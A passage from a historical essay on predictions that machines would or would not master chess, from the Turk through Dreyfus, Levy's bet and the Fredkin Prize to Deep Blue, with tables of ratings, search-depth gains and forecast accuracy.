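Greenblatt's selective program could also combine the two methods Dreyfus had distinguished, searching everything and pruning. Its operators could set it to consider all legal moves for the first few plies and only plausible ones after that, so that it would not fall into a simple trap two moves ahead.

The other half of the dilemma is overstated. A mistake about chess is a reason to distrust Dreyfus's habit of inferring limits from early failures, but it does not refute his arguments about everyday language. Those arguments depend on an open-ended list of relevant facts, which he had expressly said chess does not have. Papert also read him carelessly in places. He called the complex formal area "unprogrammable", although Dreyfus had allowed some success there, and titled a section "Computers Can't Play Chess", which Dreyfus never wrote.

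Papert's defense of Simon was stronger. Dreyfus had accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of keeping silent about their program's failures, and had criticized a 1962 article on forced checkmates for mentioning only in passing that its method relied on continuing checks. Papert found the restriction stated in four places in the article. He also noted that a frank account of how poorly the programs played had come out four months later, and that Dreyfus quoted from it.

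### What changed in 1972

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) retold the story and included his own defeat. He took some credit for Mac Hack, writing that AI workers had produced "a reasonably competent program" because his exposé had embarrassed them. He also answered the futurist Alvin Toffler, who in *Future Shock* had taken him to mean that no computer would ever play even amateur chess. Dreyfus insisted that the sentence was "simply a correct report of the state of the art" in 1965.

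He then argued that progress had stopped again, because Mac Hack had lost all its tournament games in the previous two years and seemed to have reached "a point of saturation". He called the computer "at best a class C amateur", meaning a rating between 1400 and 1599. He was about right about the program's strength. Communications of the ACM puts it at around 1600 shortly before the first American computer championship, in 1970, and compares it to a good high school player. Dreyfus was also correcting a real exaggeration, because Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, had written in 1968 that machines could already play "at championship level". But he was generalising from one program. He reported an explanation from Arthur Samuel, who had written the best checkers program, that each new piece of chess knowledge made the rules for choosing plausible moves more unwieldy. That is a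 reason to expect trouble for programs that depend heavily on such rules. Dreyfus took it to show that programs needed something like a master's way of seeing the board, and again passed over the option of relying less on move selection.

Dreyfus now describes chess slightly more mildly than before. He says it is "only partially programmable", and calls it "an empirical question" how far heuristic programs can go before they need the human abilities. As in 1965, his conclusion is harsher than his analysis. In the closing pages he lists game playing among the activities that depend on the human way of being in the world, which he calls "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques".

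Dreyfus also reclassified checkers without saying so. In 1965 he had listed it with nim among the simple formal games that computers could master. In the 1972 table, tic-tac-toe takes its place, and the text treats Samuel's checkers program, alongside chess, as an example of heuristics working "to some extent" in the complex formal area. Papert's arithmetic may well be the reason, since Dreyfus thanks him in the acknowledgements. The change made the classification more accurate but much less useful for prediction. Samuel's program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, as Dreyfus himself had reported. If a program could play a complex formal game that well, then putting chess in the same category was no longer much of a reason to expect chess programs to stay weak.

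### How the claims turned out

Dreyfus was right about the forecast that provoked him. No computer was close to the championship in 1967 or in 1972. This was the easiest of his judgements, and others had reached it without his philosophy. Hans Berliner, for example, reached it because he knew how well masters played.

Dreyfus deserves more credit for doubting that programmers could write down what strong players know. Researchers had assumed that they would find the rules if they listened to enough players, and Dreyfus saw early that the players might have no such rules to give. By 1997 Simon had come to a similar view of hand-written programs, but he expected machines to learn the patterns for themselves. Dreyfus thought that this would take a different kind of computer, though the chess programs that eventually learned from their own games ran on digital computers.

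The claim that significant developments must await non-digital computers was therefore wrong about chess, as Deep Blue had shown by 1997. Dreyfus's evidence for the claim was that programs lost their games, so their later victories count against it, even if a defender replies that he meant developments in playing as people do, by zeroing in. The "only practical" passage does not save the claim either. It shows that he could have avoided the mistake, because he knew that the obstacle in chess was the amount of calculation, but he treated that obstacle as fixed.

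Dreyfus did not move the goalposts in any of this. In both 1965 and 1972 he held researchers to their own forecast that a machine would become world champion, and he did not offer amateur chess, or any other level of play, as proof that a machine could think. Papert did not either. He wrote in the same memo that a program which does one thing well is "at best more like an idiot savant" than an intelligent person, however well it plays chess. He also saw that this reasoning could let a critic refuse forever to call a machine intelligent by "always demanding one more line of proof". The critic could object that the machine was programmed and had not learned, or that it had learned only under artificial conditions.

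## Who else said that machines would never master chess, and what exactly did they rule out?

People denied that a machine could play chess long before computers existed. They were arguing about the Turk, a life-size figure in Turkish dress that sat behind a wooden cabinet and played against members of the audience. The Hungarian nobleman Wolfgang von Kempelen built it in 1769, and the showman Johann Maelzel later toured with it in Europe and the United States. A human player hidden in the cabinet controlled the figure, which usually won. Several writers guessed that it was a fake, and some argued that it had to be, because no machine could do what the Turk appeared to do.

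### The Turk and the argument from clockwork

In the earliest of these denials, the English writer Philip Thicknesse reportedly called it "UTTERLY IMPOSSIBLE" for an automaton to move the pieces properly in answer to a stranger's moves. Duke (2008) quotes him in a comment on a website about chess variants and places the words in the Monthly Review in 1783. Thicknesse's known attack on the Turk is a 1784 pamphlet, *The speaking figure, and the automaton chess-player, exposed and detected*, so Duke may have the wrong publication, and the comment is a weak source for the exact wording.

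In *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player of Mr. De Kempelen* (1821), Robert Willis conceded that mechanism could do surprising things, but held that its movements are always limited and uniform. He wrote that it "cannot be made to vary its operations" to suit the changing circumstances of a game, because that is "the province of intellect alone". He also noticed that the Turk sometimes made 63 moves after a single winding, and that Maelzel once wound it twice without a move in between, yet the key always seemed to turn the same number of times. Willis concluded that the key drove nothing, and he drew plans to show how a man of ordinary size could hide inside and work the arm.

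His general claim was true of the clockwork he knew but not of machines in general. Torres y Quevedo's 1914 endgame machine could answer any move of the lone king, so it varied its operations according to its opponent's moves.

Edgar Allan Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, and published "Maelzel's Chess-Player" in April 1836 (reprinted in Pollin 1997, *April 1836 (Texts)*). He compared the Turk with the calculating machine of the English mathematician Charles Babbage. Each step in a calculation is fixed by what came before, he wrote, so it is easy to imagine a mechanism that carries it out. But "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other," and after a few moves different spectators would recommend different continuations. Even if the machine's own moves were fixed, the opponent's free choices would keep interrupting them. Poe thought it "quite certain" that a mind directed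 the Turk, and added that this could be proved mathematically without examining the machine.

A chess machine doesn't need to deduce a whole game from its first move, which Poe rightly said was impossible. It needs a rule, such as Shannon's minimax procedure, that produces a move from any position and can be applied again after the opponent replies. According to History of Information's *Edgar Allan Poe Explains the Operation of von Kempelen's Turk*, Babbage's first machine lacked conditional branching, the ability to use the result of one operation to decide what to do next. Babbage later included it in the design of his Analytical Engine. He started with noughts and crosses, and in July 1864 The Spectator reported his view, contrary to Poe's, that automatons built on the same general theory as his calculating machines could, in principle, play every game of skill.

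Poe had another, less often quoted argument that is hard to reconcile with the first. The Turk occasionally lost, and a real machine, he wrote, "would always win". He reasoned that once an inventor had found the principle that let a machine play a game, extending it would let the machine win one, and extending it further would let it win every game. He thought the last step was no harder in principle than the first. He was partly right, since searching to the end of the game uses the same procedure as searching two moves ahead. But in practice the difference was enormous, and for most of the history of computer chess, machines played legally and lost. Even perfect play may not win every game, because the best moves by both sides may lead to a draw.

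He also expected machines to move at a regular pace, and counted the Turk's uneven timing as evidence of a man inside. But a real machine's timing could be uneven too. Winter's *Chess and Computers* includes a game from about 1980 in which the British master Harry Golombek noted that his electronic opponent had spent almost half an hour on one hopeless move.

Poe didn't need any of this to expose the Turk. He had noticed that if a player made a move and took it back just as the figure's shoulder began to stir, the arm stopped, even though Maelzel had his back turned and had not yet taken the move back on the Turk's own board. This was good evidence that somebody inside the cabinet was watching, and Poe would have been on safer ground if he had limited his claims to the Turk.

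### Taube and the meaning of "play"

Mortimer Taube had a doctorate in philosophy and ran Documentation Incorporated, where he developed ways of finding documents with punched cards and machine readers. In a 1960 letter he wrote that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". He did not mean that programs would always play badly, though the sentence looks that way in lists of failed predictions, which usually quote it on its own.

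Taube gave the example of an empty line on the board. A human player sees that nothing stands between two pieces, while a digital machine has to establish it by a series of calculations. Taube accepted that these calculations could approximate what the player sees, but denied that they were the same thing. He wrote that much of the enjoyment of chess comes from the way the pieces are laid out in space, which a machine can handle only by elimination. He concluded that machines could not play games at all in the ordinary sense of the word "game", and complained that the word had been "redefined by computer enthusiasts with nothing more serious to do".

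Even a machine that won every game would not refute Taube's claim, so Deep Blue did not refute it and no later program could. The claim is still open to argument. A person blind from birth can learn chess, and nobody would deny that she is really playing just because she has never seen an empty line. If sight is not essential, Taube needed to say which experience is. It cannot be enjoyment, since a professional who is sick of the game still plays it.

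Taube said that enthusiasts had changed what counts as "playing" so that machines could succeed. This is the charge of moving the goalposts, made against the enthusiasts instead of the skeptics.

### Hofstadter's bored champion

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter ended a chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) with ten questions about artificial intelligence and his own speculative answers, which he warned might change. One question was whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. His answer began with "No", but he went on to say that there might well be programs that could beat anyone at chess, though "they will not be exclusively chess players". They would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. If asked for a game, such a program might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

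Hofstadter's reasoning has two steps. Beating everyone at chess takes real intelligence, and real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", or see a task from outside. A program with that ability could not be confined to chess. Deep Blue refuted the first step, because it beat Kasparov and could do nothing except play chess. In 1996 Hofstadter himself gave up the idea that chess requires thought. The second step may still be right, but chess provides no evidence about it, since champion programs turned out not to need that kind of intelligence.

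Hofstadter expected more of a champion program than its builders did, but he was not claiming that machines have a limit. Newell, Shaw and Simon, who were optimists, had made the same mistake in 1958 when they supposed that a successful chess machine would have to get at the core of human intellect. Hofstadter deserves credit for making a claim that could turn out to be false, and a champion program that played only chess refuted it eighteen years later.

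### What strong players said

Some grandmasters did scoff at computers, as they are reputed to have done. Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) reported that the chess establishment had held the machines in contempt until 1976, when a Northwestern University program won a tournament section against human players. But someone could scorn the programs of the day without predicting that machines would never master chess, and the statements Winter has collected from old magazines and books disagree more than the grandmasters' reputation suggests.

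In 1963 the British Chess Magazine reported a discussion on Moscow television about whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Yuri Averbakh thought that in about 35 years scientists could build a machine fit to compete with masters and even grandmasters. David Bronstein guessed that there would be separate championships. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, compared chess with music and maintained that a machine could not play better chess than a man, just as a mechanical composer could not rival human fantasy. His reason was not tied to the year 2000, so it is fair to read him as saying "never", although this is the magazine's summary and not his own words.

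Smyslov lived to see his prediction fail. In 2004, while preparing a book of his best games, he went over one of them with a computer, which found many mistakes. "Yes, the computer can outdo anyone now," he said. He did not suggest that chess had been a poor test of intelligence.

In *The Personality of Chess* (1963), Al Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg had no doubt that a machine would one day play very skilfully. They thought humans were likely to keep the championship "for centuries to come", but only in the absence of "a fantastic superspeed electronic brain". Without that condition the prediction would look foolish, but Deep Blue seems fast enough to count as the exception.

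David Levy, a Scottish International Master who had bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, came closer to a flat denial. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes him in about 1973 as "tempted to speculate" that no program would become an International Master before the turn of the century. He added that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". By 1979 he had changed his mind. He told Omni magazine that ten years earlier he would have called the idea nonsense, but he was now "absolutely sure" that a computer would be world champion in due course.

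Levy recalled that a program first impressed him at a tournament in Stockholm in 1974. He was explaining a position to the audience and said he would be very surprised if the program gave up a piece for a purely positional advantage, which it then did. In the same interview, he insisted that a chess program "isn't thinking" and merely carries out instructions. So eighteen years before a machine beat the champion, Levy already believed that it would happen and that it would not amount to thought. If he had repeated the second point in 1997, it would not have been a new objection invented to diminish the machine's success.

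Kasparov made the two best-known denials. One came at a press conference in Paris in January 1988, when someone asked him whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000 and he replied, "No way." The quotation comes from a Scientific American article by Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who had built the chess computer Deep Thought. He was presumably thinking of serious games, because a program had beaten the grandmasters Robert Hübner and Michael Stean at blitz, a very fast form of chess, in 1977. The forecast failed before the end of 1988, when Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament.

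In 1989 the French magazine Jeux & Stratégie asked Kasparov about Larsen's defeat by a computer, and whether a computer would one day be world champion. In Winter's translation he answered "Ridiculous!" and then, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He added that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination, and asked whether the interviewer could picture a machine writing a novel or conducting the interview. Deep Blue proved him wrong about never losing to a machine when it beat him in 1997, but the match did not settle his broader claim about intelligence, which extended well beyond chess.

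By then Kasparov was contradicting open predictions by people in the field. In *Computer slayer*, his Spectator column that March, Keene (1989) reported that Hans Berliner expected computers to outplay the world champion within four years. His prediction was four years too early.

Two other world champions had given machines a better chance. Bobby Fischer told readers of the magazine Boys' Life in 1968 that he thought a computer could eventually become champion, since "it can't be as hard as getting a man on the moon", although he hoped not to live to see it. Mikhail Botvinnik, who was writing a chess program himself, told Sports Illustrated that "Man is limited, man gets tired". Later doubts among grandmasters were often only about timing. In Simon and Seirawan (1997), Yasser Seirawan admitted that he had expected Kasparov to win quite easily, but he also thought a human defeat was inevitable,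 if not in 1997 then perhaps in 2007.

### Panels, polls and people without names

At the 1984 conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a panel could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* mentions the disagreement in one sentence and names nobody, so the panel may have included several convinced sceptics, only one, or just people who declined to commit themselves. The episode shows that specialists still considered the question open thirteen years before Deep Blue's win.

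After the last round of a North American championship for chess programs in the early 1980s, the participants compared forecasts. Most expected a computer champion by 2000 or shortly afterwards. A few said it would never happen, but their names have not been passed down with the story.

At the 1989 world computer chess championship in Edmonton, Levy and Monroe Newborn, another writer of chess programs, asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a computer would defeat the world champion. David Cahlander answered "never", while the answers that gave a year averaged 2005. Jay Whitley summarised the results in an online discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993). He listed only a handful of individual replies, so others may also have answered "never", and he didn't include Cahlander's reasons.

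Paul Rubin, in a reply to Whitley, used "never" for a prediction about champions rather than machines. He guessed that a computer would beat the champion in a single game in 1996, which is when it happened. For a whole match he wrote "never", because he could not see why a reigning champion would agree to one once it was obvious that the machines kept improving. He was wrong, at least about Kasparov, who played matches against Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997.

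### Sorting the denials

The table below includes Dreyfus's claim about digital computers for comparison. "Impossible in principle" means the person ruled out success by any kind of machine and gave no date.

| Speaker | Year | What the speaker ruled out | Kind of claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thicknesse | 1784 (wording second-hand) | An automaton that answers an opponent's moves properly | Impossible in principle | Refuted |
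| Willis | 1821 | A mechanism that adapts to the course of a game | Impossible in principle | Refuted |
| Poe | 1836 | A "pure machine" that plays chess | Impossible in principle | Refuted |
| Taube | 1960 | A machine that plays in the sense in which people play | Impossible in principle, because of what "play" means | Not tested |
| Smyslov | 1963 | A machine that plays better than a man | Impossible in principle | Refuted; he conceded in 2004 |
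| Horowitz and Rothenberg | 1963 | A machine champion for centuries, without an extremely fast computer | Not before a given time, with a condition | Not tested, because very fast computers arrived |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | Significant developments in chess | Impossible for digital computers | Refuted |
| Levy | About 1973 | A program with the International Master title before 2000 | Not before a given year | Wrong about strength |
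| Levy | About 1973 | A machine champion outside science fiction | Impossible in principle, put tentatively | Refuted; he had withdrawn it by 1979 |
| Hofstadter | 1979 | An unbeatable program that only plays chess | Possible only with general intelligence | Refuted |
| Kasparov | 1988 | A computer win against a grandmaster before 2000 | Not before a given year | Refuted the same year |
| Kasparov | 1989 | His own defeat by a machine | Impossible in principle | Refuted |
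| Cahlander | 1989 | A program that defeats the world champion | "Never", with no reason recorded | Refuted |
| Rubin | 1993 | A match between the champion and a computer | "Never", because the champion would refuse | Refuted |

Levy's forecast about the title was plainly about playing strength, and it was wrong. It came true only in the literal sense that FIDE did not allow programs to hold titles, as Matthew Phelps pointed out in the 1993 discussion.

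The sources name six people who said, without a date or a condition, that no machine could play chess properly or beat the best human: Thicknesse, Willis, Poe, Smyslov, Kasparov and Cahlander. Levy is a seventh if being "tempted to speculate" is definite enough. Three of the six died before anyone had built a computer. Taube, Dreyfus and Hofstadter are the sceptics people most often quote as having been embarrassed by chess, but I haven't counted them because each ruled out something narrower or different. There were certainly others, including the few at the North American championship, but six or seven people over two centuries is a small number for an opinion that so many writers describe as common.

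Some of the scepticism people remember can't be traced to an author. Christopher Evans, who interviewed Levy for Omni, recalled that science journalists had until recently dismissed any comparison between computers and brains because the machines were so bad at chess. He did not name a journalist or an article. Those articles would matter more to the charge of moving the goalposts than anything Poe or Taube wrote, because the journalists themselves would have made decent chess the test. To support the charge, somebody would have to find the articles and then check what the same journalists wrote once computers could play.

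## How did programs rise from beginner to grandmaster, and which forecasts held?

The program Mac Hack started with a rating of 1239 in January 1967. By the summer of 1990 the best machine, Deep Thought, was rated 2552, in the lower half of the grandmaster range. In between, the best programs gained an average of 50 to 60 points a year, mostly by searching deeper. Once programmers noticed this pattern, they could forecast a machine champion from measurements, which Simon and Newell did not have in 1957.

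| Year | Program | Approximate US rating | Main technical step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack (MIT) | 1240 in January | Selective search, with a memory of positions already scored |
| 1970 | Mac Hack | 1600 | Refinements to the same program |
| 1976 | Chess 4.5 (Northwestern University) | 1700 | Brute-force search on a large mainframe |
| 1979 | A later version of Chess | 2000 | Faster mainframes |
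| 1983 | Belle (Bell Laboratories) | 2200 | Circuits built only for chess |
| 1988 | Hitech (Carnegie Mellon University) | 2400 | 64 chips generating moves in parallel |
| 1989 | Deep Thought (Carnegie Mellon University) | 2550 | A move generator on one chip, two processors, and extra depth in forced lines |

### How programs came to search deeper

Alpha-beta search made deep searches practical because it can skip moves at every level of the tree, both White's and Black's. Marsland (1991) gives a small example in *Computer Chess and Search*. White is considering a move to which Black has two replies, and White has two continuations after each. After the first reply, the continuations score 5 and 4 for White, so White would take the 5. After the second reply, the first continuation the program examines scores 6, so White is sure of at least 6. Black will avoid that reply, since the other one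 holds White to 5. The program can therefore skip the last continuation, which scores 1, because no score there would change Black's choice.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had looked at the continuation worth 1 first, it would have had to examine the other one as well. When the best move always comes first, a search D plies deep with W legal moves in every position has to score only

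W^(D/2, rounded up) + W^(D/2, rounded down) − 1

final positions, instead of W^D. With 35 moves per position and six plies, that is 85,749 positions instead of 1.8 billion. Real programs cannot order moves perfectly, since they would then have no need to search, but they come fairly close by first trying moves that caused cutoffs in similar positions. They also store the scores of positions they have seen, in case another order of moves leads to the same place. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) put the cost of one more ply at about 38 times the work without alpha-beta and six times with it.

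Programmers returned to brute force in the 1970s because discarding moves by rule of thumb kept causing blunders. Alpha-beta alone does not explain the return, since selective programs could use it too. Cray Blitz, which later ran on some of the world's fastest computers, began as a selective program, but according to Marsland the time saved by selective search was often not worth the risk. Hsu and colleagues divide the programmers into an emulation camp, which wanted machines to play as people do, and an engineering camp, which would use whatever worked. The engineers took the lead when they found that each extra ply added about 200 rating points. In 1980 Belle beat Chaos, one of the few selective programs left, in a playoff for the world computer championship. Marsland calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search makes up for missing knowledge. One playoff is weak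 evidence, but the rating gains supported the same conclusion.

Brute force caused its own mistakes, including the horizon effect, which Levy described in his interview with Omni. A program that looks four moves ahead may calculate that it will lose a knight, but that giving up a pawn first pushes the loss past the fourth move. It gives up the pawn, detects the threat again, and gives up something else. Marsland (1986), in *Chess by Computer*, shows a position from 1979 in which Belle had an easy win against Chaos. Belle offered a pawn to delay a threat that was not really dangerous, and the game was soon drawn. Most programs made such errors rarer by following captures beyond the fixed depth until the position settled, as Shannon had suggested.

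The next gains came from hardware. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle with circuits that tracked the position and evaluated it. Hans Berliner's group built Hitech, which had a chip for each of the 64 squares. The chips worked out the legal moves together, and Hitech searched about 120,000 positions a second. Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Berliner's university, then adapted Belle's move generator to fit on a single chip that was about ten times as fast as Hitech's 64 chips combined. He and other students built Deep Thought, which split the search between two processors and reached 750,000 positions a second in August 1988.

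Deep Thought combined brute force with selective search. Hsu had noticed that programs sometimes entered lines in which every move was forced, and that the program that came out ahead had just been lucky. He therefore made the search go deeper wherever it found only one good reply, and in one game this let the machine announce a forced mate within 19 moves. Simon's mating program of the 1960s had also relied on forced lines. But Deep Thought used selection to search some lines more deeply, rather than to discard moves as the early selective programs had.

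The students also did not have to ask masters for rules. Deep Thought's evaluation function had about 120 adjustable numbers, and the students set most of them automatically to match the moves in 900 master games. They judged the result about as good as the hand-tuned functions of Hitech and Cray Blitz but worse than those of the best commercial machines, and Deep Thought's strength came mainly from its search.

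By the summer of 1990 Deep Thought had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters and 86% in 14 games against International Masters. It beat Bent Larsen at a tournament in Long Beach, California, where it tied for first place with the grandmaster Anthony Miles. After Kasparov beat it twice in October 1989, the Los Angeles Times (1989) wrote that an expert could have beaten any program ten years earlier, but all except the hundred or so strongest players would now lose to the best machines. Thompson (1990) wrote that machines sold in shops had reached master level, which only the best computers had managed in the early 1980s.

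### How much was another ply worth?

Thompson measured the value of deeper search by having Belle play copies of itself that searched one ply less, then converting the scores into rating differences. Heinz (2000) summarises the results in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*. In 1982 Thompson ran 100 games, 20 per match, at depths of three to eight plies and found an average gain of 246 rating points per ply. He and Condon then ran 300 games at depths of four to nine plies and found an average gain of 217. Berliner's group found 195 for Hitech over the same depths.

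Heinz objected that 20 games are far too few to measure the value of a particular ply. If the deeper version scores 15 out of 20, a gain of 191 points, the formula Heinz uses gives a plausible range of 56% to 94% for the true score, or a gain of about 40 to nearly 480 points. An average over several matches is more reliable, so Thompson's figure of roughly 200 was reasonable. But his data could not show whether the gain was shrinking as the search got deeper, which matters for a long-range forecast. Thompson himself seems to have had doubts. A Usenet post by mclure (1981), in *John McCarthy and computer chess*, cites him for the view that brute force might have "hit a brick wall".

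Heinz showed that one program, Fritz 6, had diminishing returns from searching beyond seven plies, using 14,650 games at depths of five to twelve plies. Going from five plies to six gained 159 rating points, and from six to seven 169. Each further ply gained less than the last: 137, 118, 112, 101 and finally 84. The deeper version lost about 11% of its games at every depth, but its wins fell from 56% to 36% as draws became more common. Presumably the shallower version was making fewer mistakes that one more ply could exploit.

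These measurements can be turned into a forecast. If a ply costs six times the computing, it takes log₂ 6, or 2.585, doublings. If computing doubles every two years, that is 5.17 years per ply, so

years needed = (points needed ÷ points per ply) × 5.17

At 200 points per ply, a gain of 800 points needs four plies and takes about 21 years. The measured figures give these results:

| Program | Depth in plies | Points per ply | Years to gain 800 points |
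|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1982 | 3–8 | 246 | 17 |
| Belle, 1983 | 4–9 | 217 | 19 |
| Hitech, 1990 | 4–9 | 195 | 21 |
| Fritz 6, 2000 | 5–12 | 159 at first, 84 at the end | 31 |
| Fritz 6, if every ply were worth as little as the last | Beyond 12 | 84 | 49 |

The rule holds up to a search depth of about seven plies and becomes less accurate beyond that. It worked well in the 1970s and 1980s because most programs still searched no deeper than that, or only slightly deeper.

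The rule comes close to the right date for a machine champion when applied to the Northwestern program's rating of 2000 in 1979. Hsu and colleagues' figures imply that Kasparov's record rating was equivalent to about 2900 on the American scale, which runs higher than the international one. At 200 points per ply, gaining the other 900 points would take 23 years, until 2002, which is five years after Deep Blue's win.

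The rule's forecast was too late partly because chess machines sped up much more than computers in general. Chess 4.5 examined fewer than 1,500 positions a second in 1976, and Deep Thought 750,000 twelve years later. That is at least a 500-fold increase, where a doubling every two years would have given 64-fold. If each extra ply takes six times the work, a 500-fold increase adds about three and a half plies, or 700 rating points. The best rating rose by about 830 points, so better search and evaluation may account for the other 130.

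Longer-range extrapolations were less accurate. Hsu and colleagues planned a machine that would search a billion positions a second, about 1,300 times as many as Deep Thought. They expected it to search four plies deeper and gain about 800 points, for a rating of 3400. Berliner's group reached the opposite conclusion that year, writing in a passage Regan quotes that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time".

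Deep Blue, the machine that came out of Hsu's plan, searched about a tenth as many positions as planned. The rule still predicts a rating of about 3150 for that number, 250 points above Kasparov's record. Levy (1997) judged after the match that Deep Blue was among the world's four best players, along with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. That was enough to refute Berliner's group if one ignores the knowledge IBM added, but well below the rule's prediction.

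### Levy's bet

Levy was the Scottish champion and a programming assistant at Glasgow University when he attended an AI workshop in Edinburgh in August 1968. As he recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher at Stanford University, in a game at a party. McCarthy replied that within ten years a program would be able to beat him. Levy had easily defeated a program a few weeks earlier and thought this was nonsense, so he offered to bet £500, more than half his yearly salary of £895. Their host, Donald Michie, was sitting on the floor nearby and asked for half the bet, so he and McCarthy each risked £250. (Regan mistakenly names Allen Newell as Levy's opponent.)

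The stake grew as others joined, though nobody wrote any of the bets down. Seymour Papert, Dreyfus's critic, was even more confident and offered to bet that a program would beat Levy within five years. Levy told him that would be unfair, and they settled on £250 and the original deadline. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had helped to write a chess program called COKO, put in another £250. In about 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500 and made a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped to develop. This brought the total to £1,250, which should not be confused with the $1,250 that *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) gives as the value of the first £500.

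According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in a formal match before 1977 because no program was good enough. He played the deciding six-game match in Toronto in the late summer of 1978, against Chess 4.7 running on a mainframe in Minneapolis. His plan was to check for traps a few moves deep and otherwise make quiet moves whose purpose lay far beyond the depth of the program's search. He overdid it in the first game and nearly lost, but drew, and then won the next two. In the fourth he tried sharp, tactical chess to see what would happen, and lost badly. He returned to his plan and won the fifth game, which gave him the match by 3½ to 1½.

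That score corresponds to a gap of about 150 points under the Elo formula. Levy thought the true gap was at least 200, because he had lost one game by experimenting, but five games are too few to tell. He had also won by exploiting a weakness that most of the program's opponents did not know how to use, so the match probably made Chess 4.7 look worse than it was. The veteran International Master Edward Lasker withdrew his opinion that computers could not play like masters after losing games to the same program.

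McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid Levy, but Kozdrowicki did not. In a letter sent with his cheque, McCarthy said that he did not mind losing, but that he had expected Levy to lose to an intelligent program and was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force. The terms of the bet did not specify how the program should play, and McCarthy did not try to add a condition afterwards to avoid paying. But his letter shows that an AI pioneer did not regard brute-force chess as intelligent almost twenty years before Deep Blue's win. Levy partly agreed. In the Omni interview in which he first predicted a machine champion, he said that winning by sheer computing power would be "very unfortunate", and that he would prefer a program that looked at a few moves intelligently.

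Levy now expected a program to become champion eventually, but not by 1984. In 1979 he bet Dan McCracken, a well-known writer of programming textbooks, $1,000 that he would stay unbeaten for another five years. He won that bet too, beating Cray Blitz by four games to none, though one of the four may have been a forfeit after a hardware fault. By then he could see that the machines were catching up and did not want to bet again. Instead he and Omni offered $5,000, $1,000 of it his own, to the first team whose program beat him in a match. Deep Thought did so in London in December 1989, winning all four games, as Levy had predicted.

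### The Fredkin Prize

In about 1980, Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, set up three awards for computer chess that did not depend on one player's form: $5,000 for the first program to reach master level, $10,000 for grandmaster level, and $100,000 for world champion level. Carnegie Mellon University held the money. The fund also paid for a yearly match between the best program and a human player with a similar rating.

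Thompson and Condon received the first Fredkin award in 1983, when Belle earned a US master's rating. Berliner, who administered the fund, announced the second in *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (1989). It went to a team of students who had competed for it against his own program, Hitech. Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane, who designed Deep Blue, shared the $100,000 prize after it beat Kasparov (Los Angeles Times, *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*).

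The wording of the Fredkin awards still left some room for argument. In 1986 Marsland described the middle award as being for the first "Grand Master program", and Time also referred to a grandmaster rating, but in 1991 Marsland gave the condition as 2500 on the American scale. Levy estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher than international ones, which would put the threshold below the 2500 required for the international grandmaster title. A strict reader could also have objected to the last award because Deep Blue had won a match and not the world title, but the trustees paid it. They did not ask whether the machine could think or how it chose its moves, because Fredkin had offered the money for results.

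### Who came closest to 1997?

Marsland reports answers from five members of the divided panel at the 1984 ACM conference, and only he doubted that machines would master chess. Monroe Newborn expected it in five years, while Tony Scherzer and Robert Hyatt, who had each written strong programs, expected it around the end of the century. Thompson would not give a date but called it inevitable. Marsland's own answer was "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known", but two years later he explained that he took this view only "in bleak moments" and generally had no doubt that programmers would solve the problem.

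Many of the later forecasts come from Levy and Newborn's 1989 survey, which Phelps and Whitley discussed online in 1993. The table compares each one with Deep Blue's match win in May 1997.

| Forecaster | Made in | Date forecast | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 1984 | 1989 | 8 too early |
| Scherzer and Hyatt | 1984 | About 2000 | 3 too late |
| Levy, extending a graph of past ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 3 too early |
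| Berliner | 1989 | 1993 | 4 too early |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 3 too early |
| Larry Kaufman, a chess master | 1989 | 1995 | 2 too early |
| Levy, giving his own opinion | 1989 | 2014 | 17 too late |
| Average of the 1989 survey | 1989 | 2005 | 8 too late |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | "Perhaps as soon as 1992" | 5 too early |
| Ray Kurzweil, an inventor | 1990 | By 1998 | Correct |
| Phelps | 1993 | Early 1994 | 3 too early |
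| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 too late |

Kurzweil's forecast appears in his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, according to AGIRecord's *kurzweil-1990*. It was the best of these, but one accurate guess among so many may be luck. The survey's median, about 2000, was much more accurate than its average, which a few very late answers pulled up. Steven Edwards, who joined the 1993 discussion, had won $50 by betting in 1985 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 before the end of 1990. He then bet his winnings that a machine would be champion by the end of 1995, and lost by less than eighteen months.

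Chess masters usually expected machines to take longer than they did. Yuri Averbakh's forecast of 35 years for a machine to reach grandmaster strength was about ten years too long, and Kasparov's denial in January 1988 was proved wrong within the year. Kaufman, who also worked on chess programs, was the exception. Programmers who were making their own machines faster, such as Hsu, tended to predict dates that were too early because they underestimated how long the next machine would take to build.

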